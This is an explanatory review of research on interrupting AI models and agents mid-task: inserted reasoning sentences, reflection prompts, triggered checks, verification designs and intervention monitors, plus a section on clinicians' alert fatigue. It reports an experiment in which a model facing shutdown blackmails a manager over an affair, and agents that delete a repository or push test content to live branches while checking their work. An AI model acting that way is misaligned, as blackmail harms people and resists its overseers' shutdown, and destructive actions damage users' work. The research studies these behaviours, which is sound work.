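Some newer models are designed to accept updates while they respond. OpenAI's developer guide, *Mid-turn steering*, explains how to send a message to a GPT-6 model while it is responding. GPT-5.6 and earlier models do not support this. The message cannot undo actions the model has already taken. The losses that Wu and colleagues measured in 2025 models may be larger than those in models built to take updates. Model size may also matter. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which tested agents that use websites, large models did best when interruptions came late, while smaller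 ones did worse.

### Why inserted text may do nothing

The text a model has already written can counteract a sentence inserted into its reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much inserted sentences affect what a model does. In their main scenario, a model acts as a company's email assistant. It learns that it will soon be shut down and that the manager responsible is having an affair. In some runs, the model decides to blackmail him.

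The researchers inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested a pause. They wrote some by hand and copied others from a different model or from another run of the same model. They also had the model itself generate possible next sentences at the point of insertion and picked ones with the intended meaning. The handwritten and copied sentences hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. The sentences the model generated itself at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

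The next table shows how often the model carried on as if nothing had been inserted. It includes a test on mathematics problems and a scenario in which the model may expose someone's misconduct.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
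| Same model, at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

In one blackmail run, the model had just noted that only the manager could start the shutdown, using his passcode. The researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The model went on discussing his keycard and passcode without addressing the doubt.

Most inserted sentences changed the next few lines. In the blackmail scenario, about 62% to 65% of those from the first three sources led to an immediate change of plan. The final decisions hardly changed, so the model must often have returned to its earlier plan. A standard prompt such as "pause and consider whether this is right" could also change the next few lines but have little effect on the final decision.

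The mathematics results do not fit this explanation well, because there the model ignored handwritten sentences least often and its own most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does. A model may also ignore inserted text without recognising it as foreign. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that four recent open models detected such edits only slightly more often than chance.

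The same tendency to return to an earlier line of thought can protect a model from bad insertions. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false facts, wrong steps and irrelevant text into the reasoning of nine open models. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing something like "Wait" and returning to the problem. The smallest model recovered least well, and early insertions did more damage than late ones. The researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, so models may recover less well on problems near the limit of their ability.

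Recovery also took extra tokens. An unrelated Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the reasoning by 53% to 665%, depending on the model. A wrong step lengthened it by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models.

The two studies differ on whether early or late interruptions do more harm, probably because the models had different tasks. After an irrelevant insertion, a model has to return to its own reasoning, which is harder early on because it has little to return to. When the interruption is a real correction, the model has to discard some of its reasoning, and there is more to discard if the correction comes late.

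### A reflection prompt every five steps

In *Adaptive Triggering for Bias Correction in LLM Reasoning*, Kim, Mancenido and Liu (2026) tested a blanket check in the middle of reasoning on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. Each question has two versions. One gives too little information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other gives enough evidence to settle the question, and the right answer sometimes matches a stereotype.

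After every five reasoning steps, the software inserted a general prompt to check for unsupported assumptions. The table shows the effect on questions with sufficient evidence. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the last is a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason at length.

| Model | Average steps | Questions on which the prompt appeared | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
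| Llama-8B | 6.40 | 65.5% | −10.13 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 5.40 | 46.7% | −4.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.86 | 9.5% | +0.30 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.56 | 3.3% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-9B | 2.78 | 0.0% | +0.27 |
| Reasoning-tuned Llama-8B | 8.81 | 99.0% | +1.25 |

The same rule triggered the prompt more often for some models than for others. Gemma-9B took fewer than three steps on average and never received the prompt. A developer who tested the rule on Gemma-9B would have found it harmless, then could have lost ten points after switching to Llama-8B. Gemma-9B's score still changed by 0.27 points, so changes of about that size aren't evidence that the prompt had an effect.

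The averages also understate how much accuracy fell when the prompt appeared. If accuracy stayed the same on the other questions, Llama-8B lost about 15 points on the questions with the prompt, and Qwen-1.5B lost about 10.

The reasoning-tuned Llama received the prompt on almost every question, and its performance did not drop. Long reasoning training may have made it better at reconsidering an answer without abandoning a sound one. But one model is too few to tell, and Kim and colleagues do not attribute the result to that training.

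The prompt also raised Qwen-1.5B's accuracy on questions with insufficient evidence, from about 58% to 63%. Reflection seems to have made the model more likely to answer that nobody could tell, which helped on these questions but hurt on the version with sufficient evidence.

### Waiting until evidence builds up

The alternative that Kim and colleagues propose is a triggered check. After each step, a judge (another call to a language model) scores from 0 to 1 how far the step relies on a stereotype instead of the stated evidence. The software keeps a running sum of these scores, a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

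S(now) = max(0, S(before) + b − k)

Here b is the latest score and k is a fixed amount subtracted at each step, so that mild or isolated suspicions fade. The software inserts a prompt when S rises above a threshold, h, and then must wait at least one step before inserting another.

In an example with Mistral-7B, k was 0.4 and h was 0.6. The judge gave the first step the maximum score of 1, so the sum became 0 + 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, which equalled but did not exceed the threshold. The second step also scored 1, which raised the sum to 0.6 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.2 and triggered the prompt. The model then gave the right answer. If the second step had scored only 0.2, the sum would have fallen to 0.4 and the software would not have prompted the model. Under the five-step rule, the model finished before the prompt was due and gave the stereotyped answer.

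The researchers also tested gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 252 questions of each kind.

| Method | Accuracy, sufficient evidence | Accuracy, insufficient evidence | Prompts per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompts | 92.1% | 94.0% | 0 |
| Fixed interval | 82.9% | 95.2% | 1.00 |
| Triggered, same model as judge | 90.1% | 95.2% | 0.33 |
| Triggered, separate judge | 89.7% | 93.7% | 0.16 |

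Under the fixed rule, the model lost 23 right answers on one kind of question and gained 3 on the other. With the trigger, and the model acting as its own judge, it lost 5 and gained 3. The trigger therefore avoided most of the harm, but it wasn't clearly better than leaving the model alone.

Timing may not account for all of the improvement. The fixed prompt was a general question about unsupported assumptions, while the triggered prompt specified the suspected mistake. Kim and colleagues note that they did not test the specific prompt at fixed intervals or the general prompt with a trigger, so they can't separate the effect of timing from that of wording.

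Their figures suggest that sending fewer prompts is only part of the explanation. On questions with sufficient evidence, the self-judged trigger sent 0.60 prompts per question. If each had lowered accuracy as much as a fixed prompt did, accuracy would have fallen by about 5.5 points, but it fell by 2. On questions with insufficient evidence, the trigger sent only 0.06 prompts per question, so it was not simply picking out the questions where the model should say that the answer can't be determined.

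The trigger was not better for every model. With Qwen-1.5B, it scored 64.7% on questions with sufficient evidence, compared with 67.0% for the five-step rule, but it did better on the other questions, scoring 69.2% compared with 62.8%. It also sent more prompts than the fixed rule, and the judge roughly doubled the number of model calls per question, from 5.1 to 10.1. In a smaller test with Qwen-1.5B, prompting every two steps was more accurate than the trigger but intervened about twice as often.

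### A trigger that measures the wrong thing

The researchers also tried a signal that needs no judge. After each step, the software calculated how likely the model would be to choose each answer if it had to stop there. The score was the probability of the stereotyped answer minus that of "not enough information", or zero if the result was negative. The software then used the same running sum to determine when to send a prompt.

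On questions with insufficient evidence, the prompts raised the accuracy of all six open models in the table above. On questions with sufficient evidence, they clearly lowered the accuracy of five of the six, by 15.6 points for Qwen-1.5B. Across those questions, they turned 3,112 right answers into wrong ones and corrected 761 wrong ones.

In one question with sufficient evidence, Qwen-7B repeated in its reasoning a fact from the text, that a son had previously been caught drinking and driving. The son was also the stereotyped answer, so the signal reached its maximum of 1, and the prompt led the model to replace its correct answer with "not enough information". In another question, the same model assumed without evidence that a judge had probably had a formal education. The prompt was justified this time, but the step scored only 0.79.

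Adjusting k and h could not solve this. The best settings the researchers found for Qwen-7B produced exactly the same answers on new questions as the original settings. The signal measured confidence in the stereotyped answer, which rises with both prejudice and good evidence.

### Answers that never arrive

An inserted prompt can also use up steps a model needs to finish. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, each reflection took one of a limited number of steps. Among questions with sufficient evidence, the reasoning-tuned Llama failed to finish 8.5% of those where the probability-based trigger inserted a prompt and 4.5% of those where it did not. The prompted questions may have been harder to begin with, so the prompts may not have caused the whole difference.

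The accuracy figures leave out unfinished answers. Counting them as wrong raises this model's accuracy loss from 0.1 to 2.3 points. The agents that Vasudev and colleagues tested had the same problem on a larger scale. A pilot that leaves out unfinished tasks will therefore underestimate the disruption rate.

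## Do routine checks help agents that work over many steps?

Routine checks raise success rates by a few points for some agents and lower them for others. Checks have worked better when they specify the likely mistake or bring in evidence the agent did not produce itself. Most of this research dates from 2026 and uses newer models than the experiments on single answers.

### What is different about an agent's work

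An agent's actions change files, databases and running programs, sometimes permanently, whereas a model reviewing an answer to a question can at worst change the answer. Agarwal and Jain describe an agent that had to recover data from a damaged database, which kept its recent changes in a separate log file. The agent opened the only copy of the database before copying the log. Opening it altered the evidence, so a check at the end of the task would have come too late.

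An agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, whereas a model reviewing its own arithmetic gets no new information. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* gives an idea of how much this helps. The researchers ran ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of automatically graded command-line tasks, then rebuilt and graded each agent's first complete solution. By the end of the run, accuracy was 25.4 points higher on average. That gain comes from all the work after the first complete solution, not only from checks.

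The agents checked their work in 99.5% of the runs that reached a complete solution, although the software around them may have encouraged this. The checks exposed 61% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired about half of the errors they found. The solution was wrong 93% of the time when a check reported an error, but right only 52% of the time when a check reported none.

Telling these agents to verify their work is therefore usually redundant, because they hardly ever skip it. They have trouble choosing a test that a wrong solution would fail, and then fixing the fault. They can also struggle to interpret the results. In a 13-task experiment, Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, found that a correct report of the facts did not always lead to the requested verdict.

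### A server that passed its own test

In Agarwal and Jain's example, the server that shut down with the agent's session came from a Terminal-Bench task to write a small program that stores and returns values. Before finishing, the agent had tested the server from that same session by storing the number 42 and getting 42 back.

A general instruction to verify would probably not have prevented this failure, because the agent had already verified its work. The same test from the same session would have passed again. The agent needed to test whether the server would keep running after the session ended.

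Agarwal and Jain wrote a rule for this kind of failure. Their software checks the task description for anything that has to stay running, then monitors the agent's commands. If the agent tries to finish before it has started the server in a separate session and tested it with a later command, the software prompts it to do both. In a run with the rule, the agent again wrote a working server and got 42 back. It tried to stop there and received the prompt. It then restarted the server in a new session, confirmed with a separate command that it was reachable, and passed all seven tests.

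The researchers found these rules by running the agent twice on each task without intervention and studying the failures. They kept a rule only if a recognisable state came before the failure and a short instruction or a blocked command could change what happened next. No rule named a task or contained an answer. The final set for Terra, their name for the middle of three versions of GPT-5.6, had 11 rules. One blocks any command that could alter a damaged database until the agent has made a full copy. The researchers also tried broader rules, including general instructions to verify, but dropped them because they had no effect or tended to trigger on runs that went wrong.

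### Was it the advice or the pause?

To separate the effect of the advice from that of the pause, Agarwal and Jain ran Terra under five conditions:

- no intervention
- the specific rules
- a sham that interrupted at the same moments as the rules but gave only general review text
- an instruction to verify the result at the end of every task
- a general request to reconsider the solution

The rules applied to 14 of the 30 tasks. Terra attempted every task twice under each condition, which makes 300 attempts.

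| Condition | Passed, 14 tasks with a relevant rule | Passed, 16 other tasks | Took the intended corrective step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 11 of 28 | 20 of 32 | 11 of 24 |
| Specific rules | 17 of 28 | 21 of 32 | 22 of 24 |
| Timing-matched sham | 10 of 28 | 19 of 32 | 13 of 24 |
| Always verify | 11 of 28 | 16 of 32 | 14 of 24 |
| Reconsider | 12 of 28 | 18 of 32 | 12 of 24 |

The last column covers the attempts on the 14 tasks that a program could classify from the agent's commands.

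The sham interrupted 26 of the 28 relevant attempts and did no better than leaving the agent alone, so the pause itself doesn't explain the gain. The general instructions did not help on these tasks either.

On the 16 other tasks, the instruction to always verify may have done harm. The agent passed 16 of 32 attempts with that instruction, compared with 19 to 21 under each of the first three conditions, which were effectively the same because neither the rules nor the sham ever fired on these tasks. A difference this small is weak evidence, but it is in the same direction as many of the results for single answers.

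In the main comparison, the rules and the sham differed by 25 percentage points on the 14 tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7.1 to 46.4 points, so the true effect could be small or very large. The chosen significance test gave a p-value of 0.061, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, even though the interval excludes zero. The two methods can disagree when there are only 14 tasks. Compared with no intervention, the rules gained 21.4 points, with an interval from 7.1 to 35.7 and a p-value of 0.032. Their advantage over the request to reconsider could be zero, with an interval from −3.6 to 42.9.

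The corrective steps are stronger evidence that the wording mattered. The risky situation arose about equally often under every condition, but the agent took the intended step in 22 of 24 attempts with the rules and in no more than 14 of 24 under any other condition. However, only 12 of those 22 attempts passed. On one task, the agent had to write a replacement for an existing program. The rule made it compare the two programs properly in both attempts, but the agent still couldn't reproduce what the original did.

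The researchers developed the rules on the same collection of tasks they used to test them, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar work. They used one benchmark, one agent program and one family of models. Both researchers co-founded Failproof AI, which develops the software that runs the rules. However, they fixed the tasks, the order of the runs and the text of every intervention before starting, and they released the records, which makes the result easier to trust.

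Agarwal and Jain also ran all three versions of GPT-5.6 on 87 tasks with and without rules. Success rates were 3.4, 6.3 and 5.2 points higher with the rules, but none of the intervals for these gains clearly excluded zero, and each version did worse on between 4 and 11 tasks. The rules for one version, Terra, fired on 15 tasks and raised the total cost by 0.9%. Sol, the most expensive version, had a broader set of rules that fired on 81 tasks and raised the cost by 48%.

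### Seventeen kinds of check

Routine checks did better in a larger comparison. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 designs with seven coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It used about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts planned per task. Without added checks, the models averaged 55.1% on Terminal-Bench and 70.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for some of the designs.

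| Check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction to run and test the work | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| Reminder every third turn after the first edit | +3.8 | +3.1 |
| At the end, reread all changes | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| At the end, run and check the work | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| At the end, a message that the task is not complete | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| Review by a separate model (four designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

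The reminder every third turn, limited to four per run, is a blanket check, and it helped a little on average. With reminders during the work, agents also produced 14% to 25% less output on Terminal-Bench across the three reminder designs.

The effects differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. On Terminal-Bench, the instruction to run and check at the end raised Qwen3.8-Max's score by 12 points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. Some of this difference is chance, because there were so few tasks. Most of the designs also share one set of baseline runs, so if those runs scored low by chance, all of those designs would look helpful. That may have happened with the two Qwen models, which improved on Terminal-Bench under all 17 designs.

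The most surprising success is the message that the task is not complete. The software sent it to every agent that tried to finish, with the claim that an automated check had found the work incomplete, although no check had taken place. In the experiments on single answers, prompts that implied a mistake usually did harm. An agent may cope better with a false alarm because it can run its work and see that nothing is wrong. The alarm then mostly just takes extra time, as in the theorem by Yu and colleagues.

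Agents typically took 12 to 19 more steps after such a message from the user, and the designs that rejected finished work cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as the baseline. A fresh attempt might have achieved as much for the same money, but the researchers did not test this. They recommend against asking an agent to recheck its own work at the end.

### When a check damages the work

In some runs, the agent broke a working solution while checking it. One task was to set up a Git server that publishes each branch of a project as a web page. Qwen3.7-Max, which had a standing instruction to test its work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This removed the script that published the pages, and the agent's attempt to rebuild everything failed. Kimi-K2.7-Code had a working server when the software prompted it to recheck. It then pushed test content to the live branches, left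 it there and failed the task. Both models passed in the comparison runs without these checks.

In other cases, the agent checked the wrong thing. In a typesetting task, Kimi-K2.7-Code had to shorten lines by swapping words for synonyms from a fixed list. After a reminder, it confirmed that the document compiled without warnings, but it had made substitutions that the task did not allow. Under Agarwal and Jain's rule for this kind of task, the agent compares every changed word with the list.

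The separate reviewer, a cheaper model called Qwen3.7-Plus, did best. It started without the agent's working context, ran its own tests and could not change the files. In one task, the agent had translated an old COBOL program into Python and tested it on valid and invalid transactions. The reviewer tried a transaction larger than the account balance. The Python version wrote a minus sign where the original had no room for one, and the agent used that example to fix the bug.

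The reviewer examined every task but sent the agent back to work only when it objected, which may be why review lowered scores less often. Across the models and benchmarks, the four review designs lowered the score in 5 of 56 cases, while the eight designs that made the agent recheck its own work lowered it in 27 of 112. Review cost 13% to 25% more than the baseline on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% more on SWE-bench Verified.

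### Intervening at every step

These experiments compare whole runs, so they can't show whether a check would have worked better a few steps earlier. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) collected much more detailed evidence from 1,864 runs by two agents, built on the open-weight models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The tasks came from ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online store) and AppWorld (where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps).

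The researchers then replayed each run up to a given step, inserted a message and let the agent continue to the end. They did this at every step except the last, with four kinds of message:

- the agent's own reflection on its progress towards the goal
- a critique and a corrected next step from a critic that could inspect a copy of the environment
- the next action, chosen by a stronger model
- a diagnosis and suggested actions, based on notes about failures in other tasks

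This produced about 82,000 alternative endings. The benefit of an intervention is the final score with the message minus the score of the original run. A message can't improve a run that had already succeeded, so these runs measure harm.

On AppWorld, inserting any of the four kinds of message at a random step lowered the average score of successful runs, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the kind. An AppWorld task scores either 0 or 1, so the most harmful kind turned about a third of Qwen's successes into failures. Some of that loss may come from running the rest of the task again, since an agent can fail on a second run even without a message, but a user who intervened would have lost those successes either way.

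### Predicting failure and finding the right moment

The obvious remedy is to intervene only when a run seems to be failing. Li and colleagues tested 14 measures of an agent's uncertainty, calculated from its model's token probabilities. Together, these measures detected failing AppWorld runs moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen.

The measures were much worse at showing where to intervene. The researchers ranked them by how well they detected failing runs and by how well they identified the steps where a message would help. The two rankings were unrelated for Gemma and partly reversed for Qwen. The best guide to the right step was the model's estimate of the probability that its latest step was correct. This estimate was among the worst measures for detecting failure with Gemma, and with Qwen its relationship to failure was slightly reversed. Even this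 measure correlated only weakly with the order of the most useful steps, with a typical correlation of 0.15 for messages based on past failures.

The best chance to prevent a mistake's consequences can come well before the mistake itself. In runs that an intervention could save, the first step that a judge marked as wrong was usually in the last third, while the most useful moments to intervene were in the middle. By the time an agent makes a visible mistake, it may have little room left to recover. The best step to intervene also varied among the four kinds of message, with little overlap.

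Some failing runs are also beyond help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld runs from the same point with three choices: continue, hand over to an expert or quit. Among cases with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. The two kinds were mixed together along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them. Correcting the predictions so that runs given an 80% risk fail 80% of the time would not help, because the cases would stay in the same order.

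To test whether the prediction target was the problem, the researchers kept the same data and type of model and changed only what the model learned to predict. Its decisions fell short of the best available choice by an average of 0.51 on the study's scale of benefits minus costs when it learned to predict failure, and by 0.09 when it learned to predict the benefit of handing over.

These comparisons used an expert that always knew what to do. In a more realistic test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over from a weaker agent. A system trained on the results of interventions handed over 35% of the tasks, with a success rate of 45%. A system that responded to predicted failure handed over 48%, with a success rate of 37%. The agents in this research used small models from 2024. The advantage was small on two sets of question-answering tasks.

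The same warning sign can mean that extra checking is more useful for one model and less useful for another. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured whether an agent's uncertainty predicted how much it would benefit from trying several actions before choosing one. On FEVER, a fact-checking test, greater uncertainty went with more benefit for Llama-3.1 (a correlation of 0.43) and less benefit for Phi-3.5 (−0.16). They suggest that an uncertain agent may have several good options worth comparing, or may lack information it needs, in which case more attempts only add confusion. In settings where uncertainty was a strong signal, reversing the rule that used it to decide when to intervene lowered success rates by 23 to 37 points and left the agents worse off than no intervention.

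### A monitor with a limit on harm

Li, Duan and colleagues used their 82,000 endings to build a monitor called Value of Steering (VoS), where "steering" means intervening. It decides separately where an intervention would help most and whether to intervene at all.

For the first decision, a statistical model trained on past runs estimates how much a message at each step would change the final score. Its inputs are all 14 uncertainty measures and the step number. The training runs include successes as well as failures, so the model can also estimate where a message would do harm.

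For the second decision, the researchers set a limit on the false-trigger rate, which they call a harm budget. They take the highest estimated benefit at any step of each successful training run, then set the threshold so that only the permitted share of these runs exceed it. With a budget of 10%, for example, about 10 of 100 successful training runs would trigger a message. They try budgets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% and keep the one with the best overall score on the training data. On new runs, the monitor may disturb a larger share than the budget allows.

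The monitor can work during a run or after it. During a run, it sends a message based on past failures as soon as the estimated benefit reaches the threshold, starting from the third step. After a run, it can compare all the steps and return the agent to the most promising one to continue from there. The second method needs an environment that can go back to an earlier state, so it doesn't work for actions such as sending a real email.

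The researchers tested both methods with two agents on three benchmarks, for a total of 12 settings. VoS raised the score in all 12, by 7.8 points on average. It beat the best of five earlier methods in 11 settings, and its average margin over the best was 2.9 points. Nearly half of the total gain came from Qwen on ALFWorld. Without it, the average gain would be 4.9 points.

Another test supports the distinction between predicting failure and predicting benefit. When the researchers trained the same monitor to predict failure, using it after Gemma's AppWorld runs raised the success rate only from 69.0% to 69.3%. When they trained it on measured benefits, the rate rose to 73.4%. The difference was smaller when they used the monitor during runs, with success rates of 72.5% after training on failure and 73.6% after training on benefits.

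The harm budget also seems to matter, since letting the monitor intervene in every run reduced its gain in 9 of the 12 settings. But setting up the method takes a lot of compute, because it requires rerunning the agent from every step of many past runs. It also needs the model's token probabilities, which the makers of commercial models often don't provide.

### When intervening in every run pays off

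The same research shows that agents can do better with an intervention in every run than when left alone. Sending one message in every run raised Qwen's success rate on ALFWorld from 52.5% to 69.0%. The selective monitor, used during runs, reached 71.1%, which is hardly better given the variation between tests. Intervening in every run also raised Gemma's score on all three benchmarks and Qwen's on WebShop, mostly by small amounts, but it lowered Qwen's score on AppWorld by 9.9 points.

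Unlike routine reminders, these messages came only once per run, at a point the researchers had chosen from earlier runs, and each contained a diagnosis and a concrete next action.

Qwen gained so much on ALFWorld partly because it had failed on almost half of the tasks there, which left many to recover. Vasudev and colleagues also found gains only on ALFWorld, where their agents failed on more than 80% of the tasks. When Li, Duan and colleagues used their monitor after Qwen's ALFWorld runs, Qwen gained 25.9 points, but about a third of that came from simply running the task again from an earlier step.

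Mistakes in ALFWorld may also be easy to undo, since an agent that picks up the wrong object can usually put it down again. In experiments by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, the expert could rescue many of the ALFWorld runs that seemed likely to fail, and choosing interventions by their expected benefit helped most in that environment.

A high failure rate alone does not mean that intervening will help. Gemma failed on 31% of the AppWorld tasks and Qwen on 34.5%, yet intervening in every run helped Gemma and hurt Qwen. Qwen's success rate fell by 9.9 percentage points, so the messages must have caused at least 15% of the runs that would have succeeded without them to fail.

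## What happens when clinicians get too many alerts?

Clinicians dismiss most of the warnings their computers show them, often with good reason, but they also dismiss some serious ones. Trials have found that an alert can change what clinicians do without improving their patients' health. Warning a doctor involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as interrupting an AI agent. But a doctor also remembers earlier warnings and may give the next one less attention as a result.

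### How a prescribing alert works

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of doses, allergies and drug interactions. If the order matches a rule, a warning appears. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or dismiss the warning and carry on. Dismissing the warning is called an alert override, and some systems ask for a reason when a doctor does this.

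The rules are usually broad. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examines allergy alerts at a large hospital in Alabama. If a patient's record lists an allergy to morphine and a doctor orders codeine, the software warns the doctor because the two drugs belong to the same class. The hospital's system produced 101,492 alerts in 2023, an average of 11 for each patient who had any. Fewer than 10% were for the drug named in the patient's record. The rest were for a related drug, which in many cases carried little risk.

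Designers prefer broad rules because a missed danger can kill someone, while an unnecessary warning seems to take only a few seconds. In a thesis on drug alerts, van der Sijs lists details that would rule out many warnings but software often doesn't check, such as whether one of two interacting drugs is only applied to the skin, or whether a blood test shows a low level of a drug.

### Why most warnings can be false alarms

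Even fairly accurate software produces mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose 1% of orders are dangerous, and the software warns about 88% of the dangerous orders and 10% of the safe ones. These rates are plausible, since Van der Sijs cites a test of pharmacy software on 16 important interactions in which the programs caught between 44% and 88% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flagged up to 29% of the others. The table shows the results for 10,000 orders at the supposed rates.

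| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 88 | 990 |
| **No warning** | 12 | 8,910 |

The doctors would see 1,078 warnings, of which 88 (about 8%) would be right. In the notation used earlier for triggered checks, the share of warnings that are right is

p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of orders that are dangerous (0.01), s is the sensitivity (0.88), and f is the false-trigger rate (0.10). When p is small, false alarms from the many safe orders far outnumber the correct warnings.

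Trying to catch the last few dangerous orders makes this worse. If broader rules caught all 100 but also flagged 20% of the safe orders, doctors would see 2,080 warnings, and fewer than 5% would be for dangerous orders. They would have to read about 1,000 more warnings to catch 12 more, and they might well read each one less carefully.

In this example, the software shows warnings for 11% of orders. In the six studies in van der Sijs's thesis that give a figure, the rate ranged from 11% to 36%.

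### How often clinicians override alerts

Articles on alert fatigue often state that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. The range comes from a review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, which found 17 relevant publications from before 2005. Only nine gave override rates, seven from teaching hospitals and two from primary care.

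The full text, which van der Sijs reprinted in the thesis, shows that the two ends of the range come from different kinds of alerts. The 49% is from a study of alerts for definite drug allergies at one Boston hospital, where the override rate rose to 73% over five years. The 96% is from a study of alerts for moderately serious drug interactions in Boston primary care. The review also found an exception that the usual quotation leaves out, a hospital where doctors overrode only 27% of alerts for serious overdoses. So the range describes particular alerts in particular places and is a poor guide to override rates in a new system.

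More recent override rates vary as widely. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) examined 18 months of records from the emergency department of a teaching hospital in Seoul. Physicians entered 748,339 drug orders and received 102,887 alerts, of which they overrode 63.8%. The alerts appeared as a line of text beside the order and did not stop the physician from working. Yoo and colleagues counted an override whenever the physician completed the order without the relevant change, so their figure includes alerts that nobody read.

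Physicians in Seoul overrode 57% of alerts for the most urgent patients and 69% for the least urgent. Doctors in training overrode 64% of alerts, compared with 56% for senior faculty.

At the Alabama hospital, clinicians overrode 98.9% of the allergy alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that clinicians at another large hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. These rates depend on the type of alert, the design of the software and the definition of an override, so they do not show which hospital has more careful doctors.

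### Many overrides are the right decision

An override is a mistake only if the doctor should have followed the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. In many of them, pharmacists or doctors had checked overrides against guidelines and patients' records. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across the studies and varied greatly by type of alert.

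| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% |
| Drug interaction | 0–95% |
| Risks to older patients | 14–57% |

The most common reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Both can be good reasons, but a doctor who promises to monitor a patient may not do it. Physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they expect false alarms and choose a meaningless reason, such as the default option, to dismiss the alerts.

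The review may also confuse the share of alerts that were valid with the share of overrides that were appropriate. For one study in primary care, Poly and colleagues list 63.5% of overrides as appropriate. But according to van der Sijs, reviewers in that study judged 36.5% of the alerts to be false positives, which would make 63.5% the share of alerts that were valid. The reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts.

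Clinicians still wrongly override some alerts even when many unimportant ones have been screened out. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already removed many unimportant warnings. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts, an unusually high share. The researchers checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often and judged 68% of them appropriate. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

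Harm seems to follow only a small share of overrides. In three early studies that van der Sijs describes, patients had an adverse event after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of the studies also measured how often following the alert could have prevented the event, which was 0.8% of overrides in one and none in the other. At a rate of 0.8%, a hospital that produces 100,000 alerts a year would still have hundreds of preventable events. Masud and colleagues cite research in which inappropriate overrides carried a sixfold higher risk of an adverse drug event.

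### Overload or habit?

Researchers have explained alert fatigue in two main ways. The first is overload, where clinicians get more warnings than they have time to sort, and unhelpful warnings take attention away from useful ones. This explanation suggests sending fewer and more informative alerts. The second is desensitisation, where a person gets used to a particular alert and responds to it less each time. In that case, the remedy would be to replace old alerts or change how they look.

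In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both accounts with the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The records contained about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. The reminders give clearer evidence than the drug alerts because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, which left little room for that rate to fall.

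Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 16% of them, compared with 27% for those below the median. After adjusting for other differences, Ancker and colleagues estimated that each additional reminder per visit reduced the chance of acceptance by 30%. The chance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference, so a heavy workload alone did not explain why clinicians overrode reminders.

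Repeats made up about a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts. Clinicians who had overridden a drug alert once overrode later repeats for the same patient 99.9% of the time.

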